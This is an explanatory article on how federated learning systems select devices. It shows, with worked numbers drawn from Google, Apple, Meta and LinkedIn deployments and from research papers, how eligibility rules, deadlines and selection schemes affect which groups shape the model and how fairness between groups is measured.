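# Choosing devices for federated learning: does selecting for diversity or fairness make the shared model less biased?

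## Federated learning, device selection and the meanings of fairness

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. The usual example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. Each phone trains a copy of the model on what its owner has typed, and a central server combines the results without collecting the text. A Google team coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey, reports that by 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in QuickType.

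Only a small share of the phones trains at any moment, so the operator needs a rule for choosing which ones. Researchers have proposed many such rules and called them fair, but they do not all mean the same thing by "fair".

### One round of training

The participants are called clients, and the single model they share is the global model. Training runs in rounds, and Avent and colleagues describe a typical one in five steps:

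1. Phones that meet the operator's conditions check in with the server. Usually a phone must be idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
2. The server selects some of these phones and sends each one the current global model and a training program.
3. Each selected phone trains on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which change to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would reduce the error on that batch, makes a small step in that direction and moves to the next batch.
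4. The phones send back their updates, and never the examples themselves. Once enough have arrived, the server may stop waiting. A selected phone that finishes too late is a straggler, and its work goes unused. The clients whose updates the server does use make up the cohort.
5. The server averages the updates, and the result is the global model for the next round.

The standard recipe for the last step is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. It is a weighted average:

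new global model = Σ (n_k / n_S) × w_k, summed over the clients k in the cohort S

Here w_k is the parameters that client k sends back, n_k is the number of training examples on that client, and n_S is the number in the whole cohort. If three phones have 100, 300 and 600 examples, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return the values 2, 3 and 4 for some parameter, the new value is 0.2 + 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.5, whereas an unweighted average would give 3.

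These weights follow from the training goal, which is to minimize the average error over all examples. The average is taken per example rather than per person, so someone who types all day influences the model more than someone who rarely uses their phone. Choosing the cohort and weighting its members are separate decisions, and both affect whose data shapes the model.

Federated learning doesn't train on every phone in every round, mainly because adding more phones brings diminishing returns. In one experiment, McMahan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the images spread over 100 clients so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. The network needed 3,275 rounds to reach 97% accuracy with one client per round, 664 with ten, and 380 with all hundred. The experiment drew its clients at random from a fixed list, whereas a real server can draw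 only from the phones that have checked in. McMahan and colleagues warn that American and British English speakers will probably plug in their phones at different times, but they don't address that problem.

### Phones, hospitals and data that differ

Engineers use federated learning in two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are personal devices. Avent and colleagues give rough typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 selected per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably train a given model at most once, and the server generally cannot select a particular phone by an identifier. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them. Each holds many people's records and can take part in every round.

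The difference between these settings matters when reading research on selection. A rule that favours clients with few past turns needs a record of every client's turns, which is easy to keep for twenty hospitals but harder for a hundred million anonymous phones. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Fairness in Federated Learning* that the people affected also differ. A phone's owner both supplies the data and is affected by the model, but when the client is a hospital, the model's mistakes affect its patients.

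Selection would hardly matter for fairness if every client held a random sample of the same data (statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID). Any cohort would then push the model in the same direction on average. Real clients are not like that. Avent and colleagues list several ways in which their data differ:

- The inputs differ: people write the same word with a different slant.
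- The labels differ in frequency: one demographic uses certain emoji and others do not.
- The same input calls for a different answer: the likely next word varies by region.
- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

Device selection can address some of these differences better than others. If people differ only in their handwriting, one model can in principle serve them all, provided that training includes them all. But if the same phrase should end differently in Glasgow and in Dallas, and the input does not indicate the location, a single model has to compromise. A selection rule can change how much the model favors each city, but it cannot remove the need to compromise.

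### Three aims under one name

Participation fairness means that clients should have comparable chances to take part in training. The simplest version gives every client an equal chance, often by guaranteeing each a minimum number of turns. Another version applies to groups the operator can recognise, such as regions or languages. Shi, Yu and Leung (2021), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, stress that fair selection need not mean equal probabilities, because clients differ in their capabilities and in what they can contribute.

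It is harder to decide how to treat a phone that is seldom reachable. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, add up how much the model improves for a client over the whole training run and divide by the share of time that the client was available. This reveals unfairness that builds up over many rounds even when each round looks fair. But it also means that a phone available 5% of the time counts as fairly treated if it gets a twentieth of the benefit of a phone that is always available. That seems a reasonable way to judge a scheduler, though it may not seem reasonable to the phone's owner.

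Performance uniformity means that the finished model works about equally well on every client's data. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) measure it mainly by the variance of test accuracy across devices, where a smaller variance is fairer. Their definition does not require identical accuracy on every device or refer to protected attributes such as sex or race.

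Group fairness means that the global model treats demographic groups alike by some stated measure. This sense of fairness is the closest to what most people mean by an unbiased model, but it is the least studied for phones. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning and found that work on group fairness mostly covers the cross-silo setting. In most of the 121 papers, researchers tested their methods on standard datasets split among simulated clients.

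The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven meanings of fairness. Three of them concern how to pay clients for their contributions, which is a separate subject.

A system can easily meet one fairness aim and miss another. Suppose a hundred phones hold equal amounts of data, with ninety belonging to speakers of one dialect and ten to speakers of another. If the server picks ten phones at random each round, every phone has the same chance of being chosen, which fully satisfies participation fairness. But on average, nine in ten updates still come from the majority dialect, and the keyboard may keep changing the other dialect's words as if they were mistakes.

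### Measuring a gap between groups

Four measures recur in this literature. In the definitions, Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the true value and A is the group, with A = 0 for the group at risk of disadvantage. The first two definitions come from *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021).

- Statistical parity difference: SPD = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). This compares how often each group gets a positive prediction.
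- Equal opportunity difference: EOD = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). This makes the same comparison, but only among people for whom the positive prediction is correct (the true positive rate).
- Accuracy gap: the accuracy for the best-served group minus the accuracy for the worst-served group.
- Worst-group accuracy: the accuracy for the worst-served group, taken by itself.

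For SPD and EOD zero means parity, and a negative value means that group 0 comes off worse. Many papers drop the sign. Suppose a health app offers a free heart check to users whom its model predicts to need one, and suppose the predictions for ten women (A = 0) and ten men (A = 1) come out like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Need the check and get the offer | 2 | 4 |
| Need the check and get no offer | 2 | 1 |
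| Do not need it but get the offer | 1 | 1 |
| Do not need it and get no offer | 5 | 4 |
| Rate of offers | 3/10 = 0.3 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| True positive rate | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 7/10 = 0.7 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

The SPD is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the EOD is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The accuracy gap is 0.1 and the worst-group accuracy is 0.7. The gap in true positive rates, which count only the people who need the check, is therefore three times the gap in accuracy. Reporting only accuracy would make this model look much better for women than it is.

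Even a model that never made a mistake would have an SPD of −0.1, because four of the women and five of the men need the check. An SPD of zero is the right target only for someone who thinks offers should be equal regardless of need. For a keyboard, neither SPD nor EOD means much, since no next word is the "good" outcome. Avent and colleagues suggest that fairness in such cases is better understood as equal access to a model that works, which is a reason to use the two accuracy measures.

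A known weakness of the accuracy gap is that a developer can close it by making the model worse for men. If accuracy for men falls to the 0.7 that women already get, the gap disappears but no woman is better off. Worst-group accuracy does not improve in that case. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to training by minimising the error of the group with the highest error.

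The table also shows how a model can have performance uniformity without group fairness. Suppose ten clinics train a model together, each with patients exactly like the twenty above. The model is right for 15 of the 20 at every clinic, so accuracy is 0.75 everywhere and its variance is zero, but the EOD is still −0.3. Papadaki and colleagues identified conditions that rule out such a conflict for worst-case error. For instance, if each group has some client that holds only that group's data, the best model for the worst-off client is also the best model for the worst-off group. Phones seem to meet this condition, since each usually belongs to one person. But the proof also assumes that a group's data look the same on every client, which fails for phones because the data on one woman's phone are not a random sample of all women's data.

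### Fair on each client, unfair over everyone

When each client holds many people's records, group fairness can be measured within one client (local fairness) or over all clients' data combined (global fairness). The two can differ because the groups may be spread unevenly across clients. The global rate of positive predictions for women is the average of the clients' rates for women, weighted by the number of women at each client, while the rate for men is weighted by the number of men.

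Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, give two examples, each with two lenders. In the first, 90% of one lender's customers are women and 90% of the other's are men. The model rejects everybody at the first lender and approves everybody at the second, so the SPD is zero at each. If the lenders are of equal size, the model approves 10% of women and 90% of men overall, an SPD of −0.8. In the second example, both lenders have the same mix of customers, but the model approves only men at one and only women at the other. Local unfairness is then as bad as it can be, but the global SPD is zero.

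They also split disparity into parts. They measure it in bits, as the mutual information between group and prediction, which is how much a person's prediction gives away about that person's group:

- global disparity = unique part + redundant part
- local disparity = unique part + masked part

The unique part is discrimination that the client does not explain, such as approving men and rejecting women at every client. The redundant part arises because the prediction is correlated with the client and the client is correlated with the group. In the lopsided example, the redundant part accounts for the entire 0.53 bits. The masked part is visible only within individual clients. Removing bias separately at every client therefore cannot guarantee a globally fair model, because the redundant part remains.

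Local and global disparity usually differ less in trained models than in these constructed cases. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a local disparity of 0.287 and a global disparity of 0.215 for the same FedAvg model. Either can matter more. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of hospitals as its example. Global fairness helps disadvantaged patients across the network, but each hospital uses the model on its own patients and is legally accountable for it.

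The local measure usually can't be computed on phones. Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFairFL*, note that a cross-device client typically has a single value of the sensitive attribute. A woman's phone can supply the rate of positive predictions for a woman, but the SPD also requires a rate for men, and with no men on that phone, that rate is zero divided by zero. A phone shared by a family is an exception, though it may not be able to identify who is using it. Ezzeldin and colleagues had the same problem with EOD. Their method adjusts each client's weight by comparing local with global fairness, and compares accuracies instead where the local value is undefined. If every phone had only one user, the method would therefore always compare accuracies.

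For phones, a group gap therefore exists only across many devices. To compute SPD, the server needs four totals: the number of women, the number of women with a positive prediction, and the same two counts for men. It can get these totals without access to any single phone's answer, but each phone must first have a record of its owner's group.

The operator controls device selection directly but can affect the gaps between groups only through the global model, so changing the selection does not necessarily change the gaps. Avent and colleagues listed this among their open problems in 2019, asking how far more diversity in federated training also makes the resulting model fairer. Someone who runs such a system, or has to judge a claim about one, needs to know whether changing which devices are selected changes those gaps.

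## How deployed systems pick devices

The server's choice of a cohort is only one of several filters a phone must pass before its update can reach the global model.

An eligibility rule is a condition that a device must meet to train. Fixed rules, such as a minimum of 2 GB of memory, determine enrolment: whether the operator can ever reach the device for training. Momentary rules, such as being on a charger, work together with the draw and the deadline to determine participation: whether an enrolled device contributes an update in a given round. The chance that a round uses a client's update is its inclusion probability:

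inclusion probability = probability of enrolment × probability of participation once enrolled

Suppose an operator enrols 90% of new phones and 50% of old ones. In any round, an enrolled new phone has a 0.2% chance of contributing and an enrolled old phone has a 0.1% chance. Across all phones, enrolled or not, the inclusion probabilities are then 0.18% for new phones and 0.05% for old ones, so a new phone is 3.6 times as likely to contribute. If the operator changed the draw and the deadline so that every enrolled phone had the same chance, a new phone would still be 1.8 times as likely to contribute because of the difference in enrolment.

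### Fixed rules: hardware, language, consent and data

Google published an unusually full list of rules for which phones could train one model, used to decide whether its Gboard keyboard should show a suggested web search while someone typed. *Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) reports that a phone needed at least 2 GB of memory and Android 5.0 (SDK level 21) or later. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), which describes Google's production system, explains that a training task can take up too much memory, or fail on a phone whose software is many months out of date. The operator has to either send weak phones a lighter model or leave them out.

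The keyboard model was for English speakers in the United States and Canada, so Google trained it only on phones with the language setting en-US or en-CA. That filter let in many phones in and around India, where manufacturers often ship phones set to en-US and owners don't change the setting. Google fixed this in later versions, but the model that Yang and colleagues describe was trained with the skew. Balancing a cohort by language or region could run into the same problem, because a phone's settings may not match its owner's language or region.

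Apple also requires owners to opt into a data collection programme before their devices can train, and Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* that this could introduce bias. Google lets owners opt out instead, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues note in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026). The default matters because only an opt-out system includes the devices of owners who never make a choice.

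A device also needs relevant data to take part in training. Apple's tasks can require a particular operating system, device type or kind of stored record. Before training a model to pick which app its assistant should open, for example to play music, Apple counted how many devices held at least one usable example (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025, *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*). People who stopped using a feature because it worked badly for them may have no recent examples, in which case their devices can't help improve it.

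### Charging, idle and on Wi-Fi

Google's software trains only while the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. These conditions save the owner's battery and data allowance and keep training from disrupting use of the phone. Paulik and colleagues list the same three conditions for Apple, and *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) lists them for Meta. Avent and colleagues call these soft constraints because the operator chooses them, unlike hard constraints such as needing a network connection. An operator could therefore allow training on metered networks, but the people this newly included would pay for the data.

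Bonawitz and colleagues at Google note that the charging and network conditions could introduce bias, since in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network. They say the memory minimum and the need for a recent Android version could also introduce bias. As a safeguard, they tested each finished model in a live A/B experiment, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. They had seen no trouble in practice, but thought this probably depended on the application and the population.

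An A/B experiment is a reasonable check, partly because it can include phones that never train. But the results are usually averages. If a new model is 4% worse for one user in twenty and no different for everyone else, the average drops by 0.2%, which is easy to miss or to offset with gains elsewhere.

LinkedIn calculated how many devices such rules would exclude before it built a system. *FLINT* (Wang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) applied three conditions to the session logs of one LinkedIn mobile application. Requiring Wi-Fi left 70% of devices, requiring a battery level of at least 80% left 34%, and requiring an operating system released in September 2019 or later left 93%. Only 22% met all three conditions.

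If the conditions were independent, the share of devices left would be 0.70 × 0.34 × 0.93, which is also 22%. The battery rule therefore excludes the most devices, and without it the share would be about 65% on the same assumption. Wang and colleagues describe the combination as deliberately restrictive and note that small models don't need a charging requirement. They also advise engineers to relax a hardware rule if it makes the model worse for people with older phones. Engineers can't tell from the 22% figure whether that is happening, because it doesn't show who owns the remaining devices.

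### The draw and the time of day

The phones that pass these filters check in with Google's server, which chooses among them by reservoir sampling. This method draws a uniform random sample without needing to know in advance how many phones will check in. To select 100 phones, the server takes the first 100, then accepts the *n*th arrival with probability 100/*n*. Each phone accepted this way replaces a randomly chosen one of the 100 already held. The server tells rejected phones when to try again.

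Every phone that checks in for the same round has an equal chance of being picked, but the number checking in varies a lot over the day. In a mostly American population, Google saw four times as many devices participating at the nighttime peak as at the daily low. At LinkedIn, the number of available devices fell to 15% of its weekly peak.

People who charge their phones at night don't necessarily dominate the model, because a phone's number of turns depends on both its chance of selection in each round and how many rounds the server runs while it is available. Suppose 10,000 phones are available at midnight and 2,500 at noon, and each round takes 130 of them. A phone's chance of selection is 1.3% in a midnight round and 5.2% in a noon round. If the server ran rounds equally often at both times, a noon phone would get four times as many turns as a midnight phone on average. But a shortage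 of phones also slows the rounds down. If the server completes a quarter as many rounds at noon, phones in both groups average the same number of turns, and if it completes fewer than that, noon phones get fewer turns.

In practice, phones available at unpopular times seem able to contribute either less or more than other phones. Yang and colleagues found that training made almost no progress around noon. Daly and colleagues, describing a later Google system, report that phones available at unpopular times were more likely to be selected. An operator has to count the contributions to find out which is happening, because the availability curve doesn't show it.

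The time of day affects which phones train the model, as well as how many. During the North American day, many of the phones training the search model were in India, where it was evening. Yang and colleagues suspected that others were older phones with worn batteries that needed a second charge. The model's average error rose during the day and fell at night, which fits their view that the daytime phones were a different population. Avent and colleagues add that selection that varies with the time of day might also over- or under-represent night-shift workers.

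In Apple's system, as Paulik and colleagues describe it, the random selection happens on the phones. Each phone downloads a list of tasks, discards those whose conditions it doesn't meet, and samples one of the rest with a probability the server has set for that task. Phones don't have to be connected at the same moment, so a round can start even when few are available. But Apple closes a task once enough results have arrived or its time is up, and ignores later results. Phones that seldom meet the charging and network conditions can still miss the task.

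### Spare phones and deadlines

The server may not use the work of every phone it selects. For the search model, Google aimed for 100 phones per round but accepted as few as 80. The phones had two minutes to report, and the round counted only if at least 80% of them reported in time. A valid round could therefore use as few as 64 updates.

Someone may pick up the phone, or the connection may fail. Bonawitz and colleagues put the average loss from such causes at 6% to 10%. The server compensates by over-selection, which means starting with more phones than it needs. Avent and colleagues give the formula:

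M′ = M / (1 − d)

Here M is the number of updates the server needs, d is the fraction of phones it expects to lose, and M′ is the number of phones it starts with. To get 100 updates with a 10% loss, it has to start with 112 phones. Google typically selected 130% of its target, which allows for a 23% loss. The extra phones let the server finish without waiting for slow ones. If it starts with 130, between 8 and 13 drop out, about 117 to 122 can finish, and the server can close the round when the fastest 100 have sent their updates.

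Google's logs match this arithmetic. Of about 1.5 million training sessions in one population, 75% ended with an accepted update and 2% were interrupted. In another 22%, the phone finished training, but the server rejected its update because it arrived too late.

Discarding a fifth of the work for lateness wastes electricity, and it can also bias the model if some kinds of phones are late more often than others. Avent and colleagues warn that the phones that finish first tend to have faster processors, better connections and less data to process. Huba and colleagues measured this on nearly 100 million Android phones training a next-word model for Meta. The slowest phones often had the most examples, so the deadline excluded heavy users as well as people with cheap phones.

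Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For the clients with the most data, perplexity was 47.8 when the server waited for every client it had selected and 73.2 when it over-selected by 30%. But waiting took 131 hours, compared with 19 hours for over-selection.

Meta avoided this problem by abandoning rounds. In asynchronous training, each phone starts and finishes independently, and the server updates the model whenever it has collected a set number of updates, such as 100. The server still uses late updates, weighting each one by a factor that depends on how many times the model has changed since the phone started. Training this way took 18 hours and gave a perplexity of 38.5 for heavy users. Some of the improvement came from updating the model more often rather than from including slow phones. But the participants also had almost exactly the same amounts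 of training data as the unfiltered population, which was not the case with over-selection.

Meta limited training to four minutes, so the "unfiltered" baseline probably also excluded phones that needed longer. With asynchronous training, phones that can finish within the limit no longer compete on speed, but phones that can't finish in time, or that never meet the charging and Wi-Fi conditions, still don't contribute.

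### Rules that favour fast or useful phones

The companies' systems choose among waiting phones largely at random. Researchers have proposed ranking the phones instead, to speed up training. One slow phone can hold up a whole round, and *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that mobile devices can differ by a factor of ten or more in how fast they run a model.

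Nishio and Yonetani (2018), in *Client Selection for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Resources in Mobile Edge*, proposed FedCS, which fits as many phones as possible into a round of fixed length. The server requests information about computing power and connection from a random set of phones, then estimates how much time each would add to the round. *Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks* (2019) describes how the server then repeatedly selects the phone that would add the least time, until the estimated total reaches the deadline.

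Suppose the deadline is ten minutes and five phones would add 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 minutes. The server takes the first three, for a total of six minutes, and stops because the next would bring it to eleven. Three phones is the most that can fit. But if the same five phones come up again tomorrow, the server will leave out the same two. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2023) objects that FedCS may favour devices with more computing power, whose data may not represent the population.

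Oort, which Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Oort*, also considers what a phone's data could teach the model. It gives client i the score

Util(i) = |B_i| × √( (1/|B_i|) × Σ Loss(k)² ) × (T / t_i)^α

where the last factor applies only if t_i is greater than T. B_i is the set of examples on the client, and Loss(k) is the model's error on example k. T is the preferred length of a round, t_i is the time the client takes, and α sets the penalty for slowness. The part before the penalty is large when a client has many examples that the model gets badly wrong. Lai and colleagues use error as a cheap stand-in for how much an example would change the model, since training computes it anyway.

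When someone has an old phone and unusual data, the data tends to raise the phone's score, while its slowness lowers it. The experiments set α to 2, so a phone that takes twice the preferred time T has its score cut to a quarter. It would need four times the typical error of an otherwise identical fast phone to match that phone's score. Oort reduces this disadvantage by raising the scores of clients it hasn't chosen for a long time, and by lengthening T when the clients it has been choosing become less useful for training. It also reserves places for clients it has never tried, but it prefers the faster ones when it can estimate their speed.

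In simulations, Oort reached a target accuracy between 1.2 and 14.1 times as fast as random selection. Lai and colleagues also tested what happens when the operator wants clients to have equal numbers of turns. They replaced the score with a mixture, in which a setting f runs from 0 (only the score above) to 1 (only equal turns). These are the results for an image classifier:

| Selection | Hours to target accuracy | Final accuracy | Variance in turns per client |
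|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 | 57.3% | 0.39 |
| Oort, f = 0 | 5.8 | 64.2% | 6.52 |
| Oort, f = 0.5 | 13.1 | 59.7% | 2.03 |
| Oort, f = 1 | 30.1 | 57.2% | 0.31 |

Giving clients more equal turns took more time and lowered accuracy here. But the accuracy is an average, so the table doesn't show whether less equal selection left the neglected clients with a worse model or improved it for them too.

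Oort also needs a record of each client's past error and speed, which is hard to keep when phones are anonymous. FedCS requires less, and Bonawitz and colleagues thought Google's system could run it, but at the time the system was choosing devices at random.

### What had changed by 2026

Google has since rebuilt its system, and Daly and colleagues' description of the new one includes the most detailed public count of which phones took part in training under the old one. The old system trained a Japanese keyboard model for 38 days, during which 35.5 million phones were available at least once, meaning that they were on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. Only 8.5 million of them, or 24%, contributed to the model. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. Phones were more likely to contribute if they were available often,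 or at times when few others were.

In the new system, phones no longer train the model. Each phone encrypts its examples and uploads them to Google's servers, which train the model inside trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that hide data from the server's operator and can prove which program they are running. A phone releases its data only to programs that Google has listed in a public log. Federated learning originally required that examples never leave the phone, but Google now defines it by the control that people keep over their data.

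The main consequence for device selection is that phones no longer race each other within a round. Preparing an upload takes little work, so interruptions are rare, and the training program can use the stored uploads in any order. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them evenly. Both versions ran 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, or 19.5 million turns. The old system divided those turns among 8.5 million phones, an average of 2.3 each, and the new one among 17.8 million, an average of 1.1.

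Apple was still training on phones in work that Ji and colleagues published in 2025. It tested its model for choosing apps in a two-week A/B test on about 15 million devices, where the assistant had to ask people which app they meant 15.6% less often. Like the results of Google's early tests, this figure is an average over all users.

Google's redesign evens out participation among phones that upload, but it keeps the earlier filters, so a phone still has to be on Wi-Fi and plugged in. The 35.5 million phones in the old system's count had all met those conditions at least once, so the 24% overstates the share of all Japanese keyboard users who contributed. The new system also has a deadline, because the keys that decrypt the uploads expire. If the keys last 30 days and Google collects uploads for six, 24 days remain for training. A phone that is on Wi-Fi and charging at the same time only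 once a fortnight will probably miss a six-day window. Collecting for longer would include more such phones but leave less time to train.

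## Finding out who is missing and what it costs them

Google's count for its Japanese keyboard model and LinkedIn's count of eligible devices don't break users down by group. If 24% of phones contribute, that could mean 24% of every group, or 40% of one group and none of another. An operator has to count each group separately at every stage, from the people who use the model to the updates that train it, to find out which.

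### Counting each group at every stage

Bias in a finished model is hard to measure directly because there is often no known right answer to compare it with. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests looking instead at how often each device can be expected to contribute. In an unbiased system, that rate would be the same for every device. If it depends on the phone's model, network or location, the operator can group phones that share those features and count them.

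The count starts with the served population, meaning everyone who will use the finished model, whether or not their phone can train. The operator then follows each group through four stages: phones enrolled, phones available at least once during training, phones sent a task, and phones whose update the server used. Dividing each count by the one before it gives a pass rate, and comparing two groups' pass rates shows where one of them falls behind. The end result is the representation ratio:

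representation ratio = group's share of the updates used / group's share of the served population

A ratio of 1 means that a group supplies updates in proportion to its size. Suppose an app has a million users, 300,000 of them with older phones, and each phone trains at most once:

| Stage | Newer phones | Older phones | Older phones' share | Pass rate, older ÷ newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 700,000 | 300,000 | 30% | |
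| Enrolled | 630,000 | 150,000 | 19.2% | 50% ÷ 90% = 0.56 |
| Available at least once | 504,000 | 90,000 | 15.2% | 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75 |
| Sent a task | 100,800 | 18,000 | 15.2% | 20% ÷ 20% = 1 |
| Update used | 90,720 | 12,960 | 12.5% | 72% ÷ 90% = 0.80 |

Owners of older phones are 30% of the users but supply 12.5% of the updates, so their representation ratio is 0.42. The ratio for newer phones is 1.25. Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 0.33, so an older phone is a third as likely to contribute as a newer one.

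The biggest loss happens at enrolment. The draw treats both groups alike, so someone who audited only the selection rule would find nothing wrong.

The operator could compensate by sending tasks to 60% of the available older phones instead of 20%. That would bring the ratio to exactly 1, but the extra tasks would all go to the 90,000 older phones that the server can already reach. The owners of the other 210,000 would still contribute nothing. If they differ from the owners of the reachable phones, for instance because fewer of them have Wi-Fi at home, a ratio of 1 would hide their absence. The counts for each stage are therefore worth reporting along with the final ratio.

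Counting updates can also overstate a group's influence, because Federated Averaging weights each update by the number of examples used to compute it. If the older phones in the table each held two-thirds as many examples as the other phones, they would supply 12.5% of the updates but 8.7% of the weight.

An operator can do much of this counting by device type before training. Wang and colleagues note that most web services already log device information with each session, and LinkedIn had seen close to 8,000 device types in its mobile application. Counting by age or ethnicity is harder because phones don't normally report either.

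The count shows who is missing, but not whether the model works worse for them. Evidence from Google's early search-suggestion model hints that it might. Yang and colleagues compared the model's results during training with its results in live use. At one setting, the share of suggestions that people tapped rose by 17.40% on the training phones and by 14.52% in live use. The model achieved this by hiding some suggestions, and it kept 88.76% of the useful taps in training but only 77.11% in live use.

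The live test included phones with less than 2 GB of memory, which could not take part in training. The Google team suggested that this might explain part of the shortfall, along with the charging and Wi-Fi requirements for training and the loss of unstable low-end phones during rounds. But they also mentioned the time between training and launch. A single average for all live users can't separate these possible causes.

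### A week in the life of 136,000 phones

Researchers outside the large companies rarely have access to a real fleet of phones. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) approximates one using logs from 136,000 phones, collected over one week starting on 31 January 2020. A popular keyboard app recorded each time a phone went on or off its charger, changed network or locked its screen. The researchers used these logs to work out when each phone would have been idle, charging and on Wi-Fi.

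They then simulated training with these phones. Each simulated phone got a real log, which determined when it could train and whether its owner interrupted it, and a realistic speed, which determined whether it met the deadline. The speeds were less precise than the logs because the researchers had timed only three phone models and matched more than a thousand models to those three. For comparison, they ran the same training with phones that were always available and all equally fast.

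With the real logs, more than 30% of the phones had not taken part when the model reached its target accuracy. The most active 30% of phones did 81% of the computation, compared with 54% in the ideal setting. These runs lasted only 6 to 24 hours, so some of the absent phones might have joined a longer one. But many phones are seldom available. Behfar and Mortier reused the logs and found that most phones were charging and on Wi-Fi less than 40% of the time.

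To find out whether slow hardware or changing states mattered more, Yang, Wang and colleagues removed each in turn. On text from the keyboard app, accuracy fell by 9.5% when only the phones' states varied and by 0.4% when only their hardware did. On images of handwritten characters, it fell by 1.1% and 0.1%. Changing states were also the main reason some phones did much more of the work than others. Hardware caused more missed deadlines. On the keyboard text, it caused 14% of selected phones to fail, compared with 2.5% for changing states.

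This suggests that an operator who considers only slow phones will miss most of the problem, because charging and Wi-Fi affect who takes part more than phone speed does. But the simulation limited participation only through those temporary conditions and the deadline. A fixed rule that excludes phones with little memory could make hardware matter much more.

It would be natural to expect the phones that rarely took part to end up with a worse model. The results don't show that:

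| Accuracy | Ideal phones | Real logs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, average | 82.13% | 81.22% |
| Handwriting, worst-served tenth | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Handwriting, best-served tenth | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Keyboard text, average | 8.15% | 7.47% |
| Keyboard text, worst-served tenth | 2.33% | 2.27% |
| Keyboard text, best-served tenth | 13.5% | 12.3% |

The rows for the worst-served and best-served tenths of phones give the accuracy at the cut-off for each tenth. Accuracy barely changed for the worst-served phones and fell most for the best-served. The variance in accuracy across phones fell slightly, so the model became a little fairer by the usual measure of performance uniformity. The paper's claim that these conditions undermine fairness is instead about a method designed to even out accuracy, which worked less well under them.

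The study's design explains why the model didn't do worse on the missing phones' data. For most tasks, the researchers had to combine their logs with standard datasets, so they paired the two at random. A phone that was hardly ever on Wi-Fi was therefore no more likely to hold unusual handwriting than any other phone. This meant the phones that took part could represent the ones that didn't, and no particular group could be put at a disadvantage.

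Yang, Wang and colleagues checked this shortcut on the keyboard text, where the logs and the data came from the same population. Pairing each phone with its own text made little difference to overall accuracy compared with the gap between ideal and realistic conditions. But overall accuracy could stay the same while accuracy fell for one group and rose for another. The study is good evidence that participation is very uneven, but it can't show whether that harms particular groups.

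Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested nearly 1,500 configurations on five benchmarks in *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*. They found that differences in devices and in their owners' behaviour strongly affect both accuracy and fairness.

### When cheap phones hold different data

People with cheap phones can have different data from people with expensive ones, so random assignment may not be harmless. Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning*, tested this at Meta, using data from a recommender system with billions of users. They sorted the users' devices into low-end, mid-range and high-end tiers and looked at one feature that matters for good recommendations. Its ten most common values were distributed quite differently across the tiers. One value occurred mostly on low-end devices, and another rarely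 appeared on them.

They then trained a recommendation model twice, once with everyone's data and once without the data from low-end devices. Leaving out that data reduced the model's accuracy for low-end devices 17.6 times as much as it reduced average accuracy.

That number is easy to misread, because Maeng and colleagues published it without the underlying accuracies. The ratio would be the same whether average accuracy fell by 0.01% and low-end devices lost 0.176%, or the average fell by 1% and they lost 17.6%. Few people would notice a 0.176% loss, but a 17.6% loss could make the recommendations useless.

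A ratio to an average can also be large because the average is small. The average includes the low-end devices, so if no other device's accuracy changed, a ratio of 17.6 would mean that low-end devices made up about one in eighteen of the total. If they made up more than that, the other devices must have gained accuracy on balance. For example, if the three tiers are equally large, low-end devices lose 1.76%, and the other two tiers gain 0.73% each, then the average loss is 0.1% and the ratio is again 17.6. The ratio shows that the harm fell mainly on the excluded group, but it doesn't measure how bad the harm was.

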